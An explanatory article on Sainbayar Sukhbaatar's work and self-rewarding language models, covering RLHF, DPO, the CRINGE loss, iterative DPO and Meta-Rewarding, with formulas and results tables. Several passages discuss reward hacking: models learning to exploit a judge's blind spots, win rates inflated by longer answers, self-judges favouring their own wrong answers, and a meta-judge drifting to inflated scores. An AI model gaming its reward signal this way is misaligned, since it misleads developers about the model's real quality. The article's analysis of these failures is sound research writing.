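# Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and self-rewarding language models

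## Sukhbaatar's work and how language models learn from feedback

Sainbayar Sukhbaatar is a machine-learning researcher who works on memory, reasoning and training methods for neural networks. He has spent much of his career at FAIR, Meta's fundamental research laboratory. He co-authored the 2024 papers on self-rewarding language models, in which a model grades its own answers and then trains on the grades. He publishes almost entirely with others, and his name tends to appear in the middle or at the end of the author list on the papers about feedback, so the ideas in them are joint work.

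Sukhbaatar earned his bachelor's and master's degrees at the University of Tokyo and his doctorate at New York University, then joined FAIR as a research scientist. Meta AI's staff pages listed him in that role as of April 2024. His entry in dblp, the main computer-science bibliography, extends to a January 2026 paper with Jason Weston, a collaborator since 2015, but gives no employer, so his affiliation is confirmed only up to 2024.

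Sukhbaatar's 2018 thesis is titled *Elements of Intelligence: Memory, Communication and Intrinsic Motivation*, and he was first author of a paper on each of the three topics. *End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) introduced a network that reads over a store of sentences several times before it answers a question. It learns which sentences matter using only the questions and their answers. *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016) introduced CommNet, in which cooperating agents pass each other vectors of numbers and learn through training what to put in them.

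The work on intrinsic motivation sits closest to what came later. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, gave one simulated agent two controllers, Alice and Bob. Alice acts for a while and stops; Bob must then either undo what Alice did or repeat it. If Alice took time $t_A$ and Bob takes time $t_B$, the rewards are

$$R_B = -\gamma\, t_B, \qquad R_A = \gamma \max(0,\; t_B - t_A),$$

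where $\gamma$ only sets the scale. Alice therefore earns most from tasks that are quick to set and slow to solve, which in practice means the simplest tasks Bob cannot yet do, and the difficulty climbs as Bob improves. On a StarCraft task (building as many marines as possible) this practice sped up learning and ended above a standard exploration bonus. When the researchers replaced Alice with random moves in a simple corridor world, performance collapsed. *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (2021) later took the scheme to robots.

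So the system made its own training signal, with no human setting or marking the exercises. Marking was easy because the simulator could check whether Bob had reached the right state, but the method only applied to worlds that Bob could reverse or the experimenters could reset. A piece of advice or a summary has no target state to compare against, so the signal has to come from somebody's judgement. Most of the methods below are ways to turn that judgement into something a network can train on.

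### From demonstrations to preferences

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives $\pi(y|x)$, the probability that the model writes exactly that response. Pretraining on large amounts of text makes the model good at continuing documents, but does not by itself make it answer questions helpfully.

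Supervised fine-tuning is the most direct remedy. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability of each response $y$ given its prompt $x$ by minimising $-\log \pi(y|x)$. Because every example is one to imitate, the data doesn't show what to avoid or which of two passable answers is better.

A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, one labeled better (the chosen response, $y_w$) and the other labeled worse (the rejected response, $y_l$). The subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing".

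The older way to use such pairs goes through a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single score $r(x,y)$. Developers usually train it on human preferences, by fitting the scores so that

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two responses have equal scores, the probability is one half, and if the chosen response scores much higher, the probability is near one. Developers normally freeze the reward model after training it.

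Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, then uses those scores to train the language model. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, commonly PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), shifts the model towards responses that score well. The usual objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

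The first term is the average reward of the model's own responses. The second is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, generally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an approximation of what people want. A model that optimises hard against it can find responses that score higher without being better, which researchers call reward hacking.

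Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, gets rid of the separate reward model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as the ancestor of a whole class of methods that take gradient steps directly on preference data. The trick is algebraic. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective is the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

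$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Solve this for $r$, and the reward equals $\beta \log\big(\pi^*(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. In a comparison between two responses to the same prompt, that extra term cancels. What remains contains only the probabilities of two language models, and substituting it into the reward model's formula gives the DPO loss for one pair:

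$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference copy. $\beta$ has the same role as before, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and the logarithms are natural. At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.63 with $\beta = 0.1$. The loss depends only on the relative size of the two ratios, so it can also fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, provided the probability of the rejected one drops by a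 larger factor.

Both routes still need someone to judge which response is better. In LLM-as-a-Judge, a language model is prompted to do this. In the self-rewarding papers, it gives written reasons and a score out of five. Researchers first used such judges to evaluate models. AlpacaFarm, a test bed for instruction-following, has a language model compare a system's answers on 805 prompts with those of Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The AlpacaFarm paper checks this procedure against 20,000 human annotations.

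### The CRINGE loss

Half a year before DPO, Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022) used a simpler kind of feedback than ranked pairs in *The CRINGE Loss*. They trained models on some texts that a model should produce and some that it should not. CRINGE stands for "ContRastive Iterative Negative GEneration". Sukhbaatar was the fifth of six authors.

Models learn from good text through ordinary training, which raises the probability of each token. Bad text is harder to learn from. An existing method, unlikelihood training, lowers the probability of each unwanted token. Jiang and colleagues had argued that this gives no control over which tokens gain probability instead, and some of these may be rare or poor choices. It would be better to raise the probability of a specific replacement, but the data rarely contains one. For example, an annotator marks a reply as toxic without noting which words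 should have been used instead.

CRINGE takes the replacement from the model itself. At each position in a bad sequence, the model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. The method sets the unwanted token aside, keeps the $k$ highest-scoring others, and draws one of them at random, with likelier tokens drawn more often. In the authors' illustration the unwanted token is "discharge" and the draw yields "absorb". The loss at that position is

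$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cr}} = -\log \frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+} + e^{s^-}} = \log\!\big(1 + e^{\,s^- - s^+}\big),$$

where $s^-$ is the score of the unwanted token and $s^+$ the score of the drawn alternative. If the unwanted token leads by two points the loss is about 2.13, and if it trails by two it is about 0.13. The pressure therefore fades once the alternative is comfortably ahead. The full objective adds this to the ordinary loss on good text, $\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{Cr}}$, with $\alpha$ setting the weight of the negative examples.

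The scheme assumes that the model's other top predictions are decent, as Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge. It is also imprecise, because each label covers a whole sequence and the loss applies to every token in it, including harmless ones.

The "iterative" in the name refers to a loop around this loss:

1. Train the model on the labelled good and bad sequences.
2. Have it generate new responses to the prompts in the training data.
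3. Label each response good or bad with a classifier, which can itself come from the original labels, and add the results to the data.
4. Train again on the enlarged set.

The classifier serves as a reward model here. Humans provide labels once, and after that the language model generates text and the classifier, a separate network, labels it.

The researchers tested this on three tasks, using chatbots from Facebook's BlenderBot family with 400 million parameters for the first two and 2.7 billion for the third. Later systems are far more capable, so the results are now useful mainly for comparing methods. The first task was to reply safely to toxic messages from Wikipedia comment pages, and the second was to avoid contradicting earlier turns of a conversation. For both, a trained classifier measured the share of replies that passed, and a separate score measured performance in ordinary conversation.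 The third task was open-domain dialogue, using about 22,000 conversations in which people had marked each reply as good or bad. It was scored by F1, the word overlap between the model's reply and a human-approved one.

| Method | Safe replies (%) | Non-contradictory replies (%) | Dialogue F1, overall | Dialogue F1, unseen topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.4 | 79.3 | 14.9 | 15.3 |
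| Reranker | 74.6 | 87.0 | 16.0 | 16.3 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7 | 92.3 | 17.5 | 18.5 |
| Director | 95.2 | 94.7 | 16.8 | 17.1 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5 | 95.3 | 17.8 | 18.4 |
| CRINGE, repeated | 99.9 | 96.5 | 17.8 | 17.8 |

The reranker generates several replies and uses a classifier to pick one. Director, another method Sukhbaatar co-developed, gives the network a second output that marks tokens as undesirable while the model generates text.

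The 99.9% safety score needs the most careful reading, because the classifier that produced it had also labelled the model's replies during training. The second round therefore trained the model to satisfy the same classifier that later tested it. A check with an unrelated tool, Perspective API, also favoured CRINGE, so the gain is unlikely to be an artefact. Ordinary dialogue did not suffer either, with an F1 of 16.6 against 15.9 for the starting model. Still, "safe" is a low standard that a reply can meet without making much sense. For example, one sample reply to an obscene message expresses sympathy and then asks whether the user has any pets.

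A second round of the loop, which trains a model on its own output, raised the score on contradictions by a little over a point. In dialogue, it raised F1 on the main test set from 17.5 to 18.0, but on topics absent from training it lowered F1 from 18.4 to 17.8, below plain unlikelihood training. Adolphs and colleagues suggest overfitting as one possible reason but leave the question open. The differences are small, and the extra round produced no overall gain on the dialogue task.

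### Pairwise Cringe and Iterative DPO

By late 2023 most developers were collecting preference pairs, not good-or-bad labels. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, adapted the loss to that format; Sukhbaatar was third of the four authors. One could simply call every chosen response good and every rejected one bad, but that spends effort on pairs the model already tells apart. The pairwise version first measures how far apart they are,

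$$M = \log p(y_w|x) - \log p(y_l|x),$$

and then multiplies the whole CRINGE loss by a gate, $\sigma\big((b - M)/\tau\big)$. When the rejected response is as likely as the chosen one, or likelier, the gate is relatively open and training pushes the two apart. When the chosen response is far ahead, the gate closes. The constant $b$ sets how large a lead is enough and $\tau$ how gradually the gate shuts. Unlike DPO, the method has no reference model and no penalty for drift, and it always includes a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response.

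The training loop carried over too. After a first round of training on human preference pairs, the model writes four responses to each of a set of new prompts. A reward model scores them, the best and worst become a new preference pair, and the model trains again on the old and new pairs together. These steps don't depend on CRINGE, and Xu and colleagues also ran them with DPO, calling the result Iterative DPO. They note that concurrent work by Xiong and colleagues studied repeated DPO more theoretically.

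In a small first test, on a GPT-2 model prone to repeating itself, DPO and Pairwise Cringe both brought repetition down from about 15 repeated phrases per response to near the human level of 0.9. AlpacaFarm was the more realistic trial. The starting point was a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations, which won 36.7% of comparisons against Davinci-003. Fine-tuning on 52,000 demonstrations instead raised that only to 39.2%. The other methods started from the 10,000-demonstration model and added 10,000 human preference pairs:

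| Method | Win rate, first round (%) | Win rate, second round (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Good/bad CRINGE | 45.9 | 47.7 |
| DPO | 50.2 | 53.6 |
| Pairwise Cringe | 52.0 | 54.7 |

A PPO model that AlpacaFarm's makers had trained on human preferences scored 48.5%. The gain from using preferences rather than demonstrations is large and hard to dismiss, but the ranking of the top methods is less certain. With 805 prompts, a single win rate has a standard error of nearly two points. The researchers averaged over three training runs, but Pairwise Cringe's 1.1-point lead over Iterative DPO is still too small to establish which is better.

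The gain from iteration is more convincing, because it appeared for every method they repeated, including a variant with an abrupt gate (47.8% to 49.9%). Its cause is less clear, because the second round added both 20,000 prompts and responses from a newer model, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

Iterative DPO was the part that lasted. In the 2023 version, a separate reward model did the scoring. It came with AlpacaFarm, had already been trained on human preferences, and stayed fixed while the language model changed. *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, which Sukhbaatar and Weston published with other colleagues a month later, kept the iterative training but had the language model do the scoring itself.

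## The argument for superhuman feedback and the Self-Rewarding experiment

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, saw the fixed reward model of earlier methods as a limit on how good the language model could become. Sukhbaatar was the fifth of the seven authors. Their argument has four premises:

1. Agents that outperform humans need feedback that is better than human feedback, because anything weaker gives them too little to learn from.
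2. Developers commonly train reward models on human preferences, so human performance may limit what those reward models can teach.
3. Judging a response is itself a task that a language model can carry out on instruction. If one model is both the actor that writes responses and the judge that scores them, it can get better at judging as it gets better at responding.
4. Such a judge might therefore pass anything that developers could have trained from the original human examples (the seed data), and the actor might follow.

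"Self-Rewarding Language Models" claims only to have opened up a possibility in the last step, and says that the effect "likely saturates" in realistic settings. The fourth premise is also more modest than the first, because doing better than a few thousand seed examples allow is a much lower bar than doing better than people.

In slides for the ICML conference in July 2024, Yuan and colleagues put the problem in more everyday terms, saying that as models write longer and more expert responses, people find it harder to read them carefully enough to rank them. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues, opens with nearly the same two points, that human feedback is expensive and that it may stop being informative as models approach human level.

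### Does human judgement set a ceiling?

Yuan and colleagues state the first premise without arguing for it. The second has some evidence behind it. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) reports that experts agreed very little when they rated responses about mental health. Their intraclass correlation on how a response handled boundaries was 0.087, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. A reward model trained on such labels learns the habits of individual raters along with any real differences in quality. It isn't obvious that self-judging would help, though, since a judge first trained on human rankings learns from the same disagreements.

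However, students can outperform their teachers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) tested this at OpenAI with a small model standing in for the human. The researchers fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. The larger model consistently beat its teacher. On language tasks, GPT-4 with a teacher at about the level of GPT-2 typically closed half the performance gap between that teacher and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. Adding a loss term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. The researchers argue that the large model already had most of the ability, and the labels only needed to draw it out.

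So a human teacher's ability does not strictly limit the student's. But the results were particularly poor for reward modelling, the task the second premise is about, in which the student learns to predict which ChatGPT responses people prefer. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They also warned that their setup may overstate how well the method works, because the large model had already been exposed to plenty of human-level work in pretraining, whereas a superhuman model would have no examples of superhuman work to learn from.

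### When checking is easier than answering

For a model to learn from its own judgements, they have to contain something that its answers lack. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this the generation-verification gap, the amount by which a model is better at picking out correct answers than at producing them. They define it as

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f).$$

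Here $f$ is the model that answers, and $J(f)$ is the average true score of its answers. A verifier $g$ gives each answer a score $\hat u_g$, and $w$ turns that score into a weight, for example 1 for "keep" and 0 for "discard". With those weights, the first term is the average true score of the answers the verifier keeps. In self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. If a model gets 40% of questions right, and 55% of the answers it approves are right, the gap is 15 points.

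Song and colleagues measured the gap in several families of open models. On mathematics problems, the smallest models had no gap with almost every method of checking, although they could answer some of the questions. Medium and large models had a gap when they reasoned before scoring. On trivia questions, the gap was below one point at every size, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it.

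On Sudoku, only the largest models had a gap, even though checking a filled grid is far easier than solving an empty one. Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8% of four-by-four puzzles, and filtering its answers through its own checks added 17 points. Smaller versions gained nothing. A task being easy to check in principle helps only if the model can carry out the check. Even where there was a gap, it shrank to almost nothing after two or three rounds of training on approved answers, which fits Yuan and colleagues' expectation that the gains would saturate.

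Later work raises doubts about how general the gap is. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) argue in *The Future of Facts* that researchers use the term for at least three different things, which concern facts, computation and aesthetic quality. When they taught models invented facts, the models could recognise a fact before they could recall it, but the gap usually closed with more exposure. The gap on trivia may therefore depend on how often the facts appeared in training. GPT 5.4, for instance, recalled the scores of basketball games from around 2013 only half the time, but accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones.

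Many chatbot requests, such as those for advice or a piece of writing, are closer to aesthetic tasks, which have no objective measure. Results on arithmetic or Sudoku are weak evidence of how well a model handles such requests.

Evidence on how well current models judge their own work is mixed, even for questions with right or wrong answers. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), models working on very hard mathematics marked the steps of their own solutions more accurately than they had written them. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports a direct problem for models that judge themselves, based on an experiment with medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from six models without knowing which model had written them. After adjustment for how lenient each judge was, models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own.

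Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, found something similar by planting errors in good answers. They asked Gemini 3 Flash to repair the answers, with and without feedback about the error, and then to judge another model's repairs. Gemini picked the correct repair 87.7% of the time on questions where it had repaired the answer without feedback. On questions where it had needed the feedback, its accuracy fell to 72.2%, which is still well above chance.

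When the same researchers used complaints from real conversations, a stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred the response that had dealt with the complaint in only 34% to 54% of cases. This figure is less reliable, because the automatic test of whether a response had dealt with the complaint agreed only weakly with human annotators. Still, it suggests that users notice faults that a strong model misses, which is a problem for any plan to replace human feedback altogether.

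### Answers that need no judge

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, concludes that self-improvement is "only as real as its verification". For some tasks, verification needs neither a human rater nor a model. Three months after the Self-Rewarding paper, much the same team relied on this in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), which replaced the judge with an answer key. Sukhbaatar and Weston were its last two authors and contributed equally.

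They started from the chat version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and about 7,500 grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. The model wrote 30 solutions to each problem, each with a chain of thought and a final answer. They then built preference pairs in which a solution with the correct final answer was preferred to one with a wrong answer. The model trained on these pairs, wrote new solutions to the same problems, and trained again. Over four rounds, accuracy on the test problems rose from 55.6% to 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%. Three rounds on harder competition problems (the MATH dataset) raised accuracy from 12.5% to 20.8%, and three on science questions (ARC-Challenge) raised it from 77.8% to 86.7%.

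Plain DPO on the first round's pairs reached only 61.8% on GSM8K, and the chosen responses became less likely during training. Pang and colleagues fixed this by adding a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response, as Pairwise Cringe had done.

They also helped settle a question the Pairwise Cringe experiments had left open: whether a second round helps because of the newer model or only because of the extra data. Most of the benefit came from the newer model, since doubling the number of pairs from the first model gave 74.8%, while a second round with the updated model gave 78.0%.

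The method still needed people to write the problems and the answers, and the gains had nearly run out by the fourth round. The check also ignores the reasoning, so a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question counts as a good solution. But computers can check far more than schoolwork. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof checker Lean and several independent checkers confirmed a 17-million-line proof of the hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, within a day of the proof's release in November 2026.

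This weakens the first premise. Feedback has to be accurate, but if a computer can check an answer, nobody has to be better than the model at finding it. The premise is more plausible for tasks whose answers a computer can't check, and the Self-Rewarding experiment used such tasks for training.

### The training loop

Yuan and colleagues began with the base version of Llama 2 70B, which had no fine-tuning. Their seed data came from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written and ranked by people. They took 3,200 highly ranked responses as examples of following instructions and built 1,630 examples of judging responses.

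The judging examples took more work, because Open Assistant contains rankings but no written evaluations. The researchers first fine-tuned a model on the 3,200 instruction examples alone. They asked it to score responses out of five and explain each score, and kept an evaluation only if the scores put the responses in the same order as the human rankings. So a model wrote the evaluations, but human judgement selected them. Supervised fine-tuning on both sets gave the first model, $M_1$. The loop then ran as follows:

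1. A separate, fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts in the style of the seed data.
2. The current model writes four responses to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each response three times, and the researchers average the scores. The instructions award one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
4. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one in a preference pair and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. If they tie, the pair is dropped.
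5. The model trains on the pairs with DPO, and the new model starts again at step 2.

The first pass produced 3,964 pairs, which turned $M_1$ into $M_2$. The second produced 6,942 and turned $M_2$ into $M_3$.

Suppose the prompt "Why do leaves change colour in autumn?" goes through the loop. The prompt, responses and scores in this example are invented.

| Response | Three scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
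| A: short and accurate | 3, 4, 4 | 3.67 |
| B: drifts into gardening advice | 2, 2, 3 | 2.33 |
| C: long and accurate, with an example | 5, 4, 5 | 4.67 |
| D: accurate but hard to follow | 4, 3, 3 | 3.33 |

C becomes the chosen response and B the rejected one, while A and D go unused. DPO uses only the order, so the pair would count the same if C had scored just a third of a point higher than B. Training then makes responses like C more likely relative to responses like B. If the judge gave C a high score partly because it was long, the model learns to write longer responses, and nothing in the loop would correct that.

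The models still improved when the researchers left out the seed judging examples, but much less. Without those examples, the model often ignored the scoring format or gave nearly everything a 4, which left only 541 usable pairs in the first pass and 429 in the second. Fine-tuning on 11,254 responses with perfect scores, with no rejected responses for comparison, brought no improvement.

The loop was less self-contained than its name suggests. The model generated its own responses and rewards, but the prompts came from Llama 2-Chat, which had been trained on a large body of human feedback. To decide when to stop each round of DPO, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude 2 compare successive versions of the model on 253 prompts.

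### Better answers, or longer ones?

The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The self-rewarding model's win rate doubled over the two rounds. $M_3$ scored higher than two strong models of the time, Claude 2 (17.2%) and an earlier version of GPT-4 (15.8%).

| Measure | $M_1$ | $M_2$ | $M_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (%) | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 |
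| Average response length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MT-Bench, writing, humanities and similar (out of 10) | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| MT-Bench, mathematics, code and reasoning (out of 10) | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| GSM8K accuracy (%) | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |

Responses more than doubled in length over the same two rounds. Evaluators tend to rate longer responses more highly, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the rise in win rate may come from length alone. The experiment can't show how much. The training judge and the final evaluator were both language models, and could have the same bias toward long answers.

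For 50 prompts, three of the authors compared each pair of responses without knowing which model had written which. The later the model, the more strongly they preferred it to the baseline, which had been trained only on the instruction examples. Their ratings agreed with GPT-4's verdicts, but the sample is small, the raters had a stake in the result, and length may have given away which responses came from later models.

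The gains in mathematics were small or absent. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades responses out of 10, the score for mathematics, code and reasoning rose by about a third of a point. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 2.5 percentage points over the two rounds. The answer-key method raised GSM8K accuracy by 26 percentage points, although it started from a different version of Llama 2 and trained on the same kind of problem as the test.

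Zhang, Liu and colleagues later tested the original method on mathematics with newer models in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), and saw little benefit. From the first model to the fourth, average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 51.9% to 53.1% with 7 billion parameters but fell from 57.1% to 55.8% with 72 billion. When the model compared individual reasoning steps, accuracy rose from 51.3% to 55.7% at the smaller size and from 55.9% to 60.6% at the larger. The averages are noisy because two of the benchmarks have only 30 and 40 questions, and the step-by-step version also relied on OpenAI's o1 to write its seed judgements. Still, the results suggest that giving each whole solution a single score was part of the problem.

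Yuan and colleagues did not evaluate safety or test for reward hacking, and they describe their results as preliminary, from three iterations in a single setting. They suggest that a better judge might catch more safety problems, but a judge with a blind spot could just as well train the actor to exploit it.

### How much did the judge improve?

The third premise requires the model to become a better judge as it trains. To test this, the researchers held back some of the Open Assistant rankings and measured how often the model put two responses in the same order as the human rankers did.

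| Model | Training | Agreement with human rankings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Instruction examples only | 65.1 |
| $M_1$ | Instruction and judging examples | 78.7 |
| $M_2$ | One round of self-training | 80.4 |
| $M_3$ | Two rounds of self-training | 81.7 |

Most of the improvement in agreement came before the model had trained on any of its own rewards. The judging examples, which the researchers had filtered by human rankings, added 13.6 points, and two rounds of self-training added 3.0. Self-training contributed more by other measures. The rank correlation with human rankings rose from 0.253 to 0.279 with the judging examples and then to 0.349 through self-training. However, the share of prompts for which the model reproduced the whole human ranking did not change between $M_2$ and $M_3$. The wording of the judging prompt made a bigger difference than any of the training. With an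 alternative prompt from earlier work, the baseline's agreement was 26.6% instead of 65.1%.

The third premise therefore has modest support. The judge improved during self-training, even though the new data contained no examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest the model became better at following instructions in general, including the instructions for scoring.

The fourth premise is harder to assess. $M_3$ was a slightly better judge than $M_1$, which had learned from the seed data alone. But the researchers did not train a conventional reward model on the same rankings, so they can't say whether $M_3$ was better than anything the seed data could have produced.

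This test also could not reveal a judge that was better than people, because it counts every disagreement with the human rankings as an error, even when the humans were wrong. If the rankings pick the better response 90% of the time, a judge that was always right would score 90%, while one that always agreed with the rankings would score 100%. To find out whether a model judges better than people, researchers would need questions whose answers they could establish in some other way.

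Another limitation is that every preference pair compared two responses to a user's prompt, and none compared a good judgement with a bad one. The training therefore improved the model's responses directly and its judging only as a side effect. Meta-Rewarding, the team's next version of the method, added training for judging.

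## Meta-Rewarding and whether a model can keep improving its own judge

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu et al., July 2024), on which Sukhbaatar is last author, argues that the gains from self-rewarding run out quickly because nothing trains the judge directly. If the judge doesn't improve, the actor either stops improving or learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Wu and colleagues therefore give the same model a third role, the meta-judge, which compares two judgements of one response and picks the more accurate one.

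### A judge for the judge

The starting point was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters and which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned it on the judging examples from the Self-Rewarding experiment, so human rankings still shaped the first judge. They then ran four rounds, each with 5,000 prompts that Llama 2-Chat had written:

1. The model writes seven responses to each prompt.
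2. It judges each response eleven times, giving reasons and a score out of five. The average is the response's score.
3. One high-scoring and one low-scoring response become a preference pair for the actor.
4. For the judge, the researchers take the response whose eleven scores vary the most, since the model is least sure about that one.
5. As meta-judge, the model compares the judgements of that response two at a time. It sees every pair in both orders, because models often favour a text for its position. Eleven judgements make 55 pairs and therefore 110 comparisons.
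6. The results give each judgement an Elo rating, as in chess. The highest-rated judgement becomes the chosen one in a preference pair and the lowest-rated the rejected one.
7. The model trains with DPO on both kinds of pair.

The Elo ratings $\varepsilon$ are the numbers that best fit the results, assuming judgement $m$ beats judgement $n$ with probability $\sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n)$, the same formula that reward models use. Wins from the favoured position count for less. If the judgement shown first wins 70% of the time, a win from first place counts 0.3 and a win from second place counts 0.7.

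Step 3 includes a rule against long answers. In the original experiment, answers had more than doubled in length. Let $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ be the best and worst average scores for a prompt. The chosen response is the shortest one that scores at least $(1-\rho)S_{\max} + \rho S_{\min}$, and the rejected response is the longest one that scores at most $(1-\rho)S_{\min} + \rho S_{\max}$. With scores from 3 to 5 and $\rho = 0.4$, the value used in the fourth round, the top tier runs from 4.2 to 5 and the bottom tier from 3 to 3.8. The responses below are invented.

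| Response | Average score | Length (characters) | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 2,900 | top |
| B | 4.6 | 2,100 | top |
| C | 4.3 | 1,400 | top |
| D | 4.0 | 1,700 | neither |
| E | 3.7 | 2,600 | bottom |
| F | 3.4 | 1,200 | bottom |
| G | 3.0 | 900 | bottom |

The rule pairs C with E, so the shorter answer wins. Picking by score alone would pair A with G and teach the model that long answers win. The rule's comparison is less clear-cut, though, because C and E are 0.6 points apart, while A and G are 2 points apart.

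### What judge training added

Wu and colleagues report that the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for evaluators' preference for long answers, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Responses grew only from 1,899 to 2,003 characters, so this gain is much harder to attribute to length than the one in the original experiment. Self-rewarding with a length rule but without judge training reached 35.5%.

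On Arena-Hard, a set of harder questions, the score rose from 20.6% to 29.1%, compared with 27.3% without judge training. Each score is uncertain by about two points either way, so the 1.8-point advantage with judge training could be noise.

The next table compares the two methods round by round. Its last columns show how often the judge agreed with human rankings and how often GPT-4 agreed with the judge's choice of the best and worst of seven responses.

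| Round | Win rate, no judge training (%) | Win rate, Meta-Rewarding (%) | Human agreement, no judge training (%) | Human agreement, Meta-Rewarding (%) | GPT-4 agreement, no judge training (%) | GPT-4 agreement, Meta-Rewarding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 25.5 | 25.5 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 61.7 | 61.7 |
| 1 | 26.9 | 27.9 | 63.0 | 57.7 | 55.2 | 60.1 |
| 2 | 30.4 | 32.7 | 64.1 | 66.6 | 54.9 | 61.6 |
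| 3 | 34.9 | 35.5 | 60.2 | 63.4 | 61.1 | 63.4 |
| 4 | 35.5 | 39.4 | 61.5 | 63.0 | 64.4 | 64.5 |

The actor clearly improved, but it is hard to say how much of that came from judge training. Wu and colleagues trained the judge only in the first two rounds. After round three, Meta-Rewarding and the comparison method were 0.6 points apart, and most of the final lead appeared in round four, when neither method trained the judge. The length rule also differed, with $\rho$ in round four set to 0.4 for Meta-Rewarding and 0.1 for the comparison method. Raising the comparison method's $\rho$ to 0.3 gave 35.8%, which suggests that the rule accounts for little of the difference, though the researchers never ran the two methods with identical settings throughout.

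The judge ended up roughly where it began. Its agreement with human rankings peaked in round two, then fell to 63.0%, slightly below its level before the loop. By round four, a judge that had not been trained at judging matched GPT-4 on self-chosen pairs almost exactly as often as the Meta-Rewarding judge did. On a separate set of 170 pairs ranked by GPT-4, the Meta-Rewarding judge scored 57.4% and the other judge 53.0%, but the Llama model before any of this training scored 56.0%, and guessing would score 50%.

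Judge training stopped after two rounds because the meta-judge had become unreliable. When two judgements gave different scores, it picked the one with the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time a round later. When the scores were equal, it went from picking the judgement shown first 48% of the time to 88%. Training on these verdicts raised the average score the judge gave from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of five, which left little room to separate a good response from a better one.

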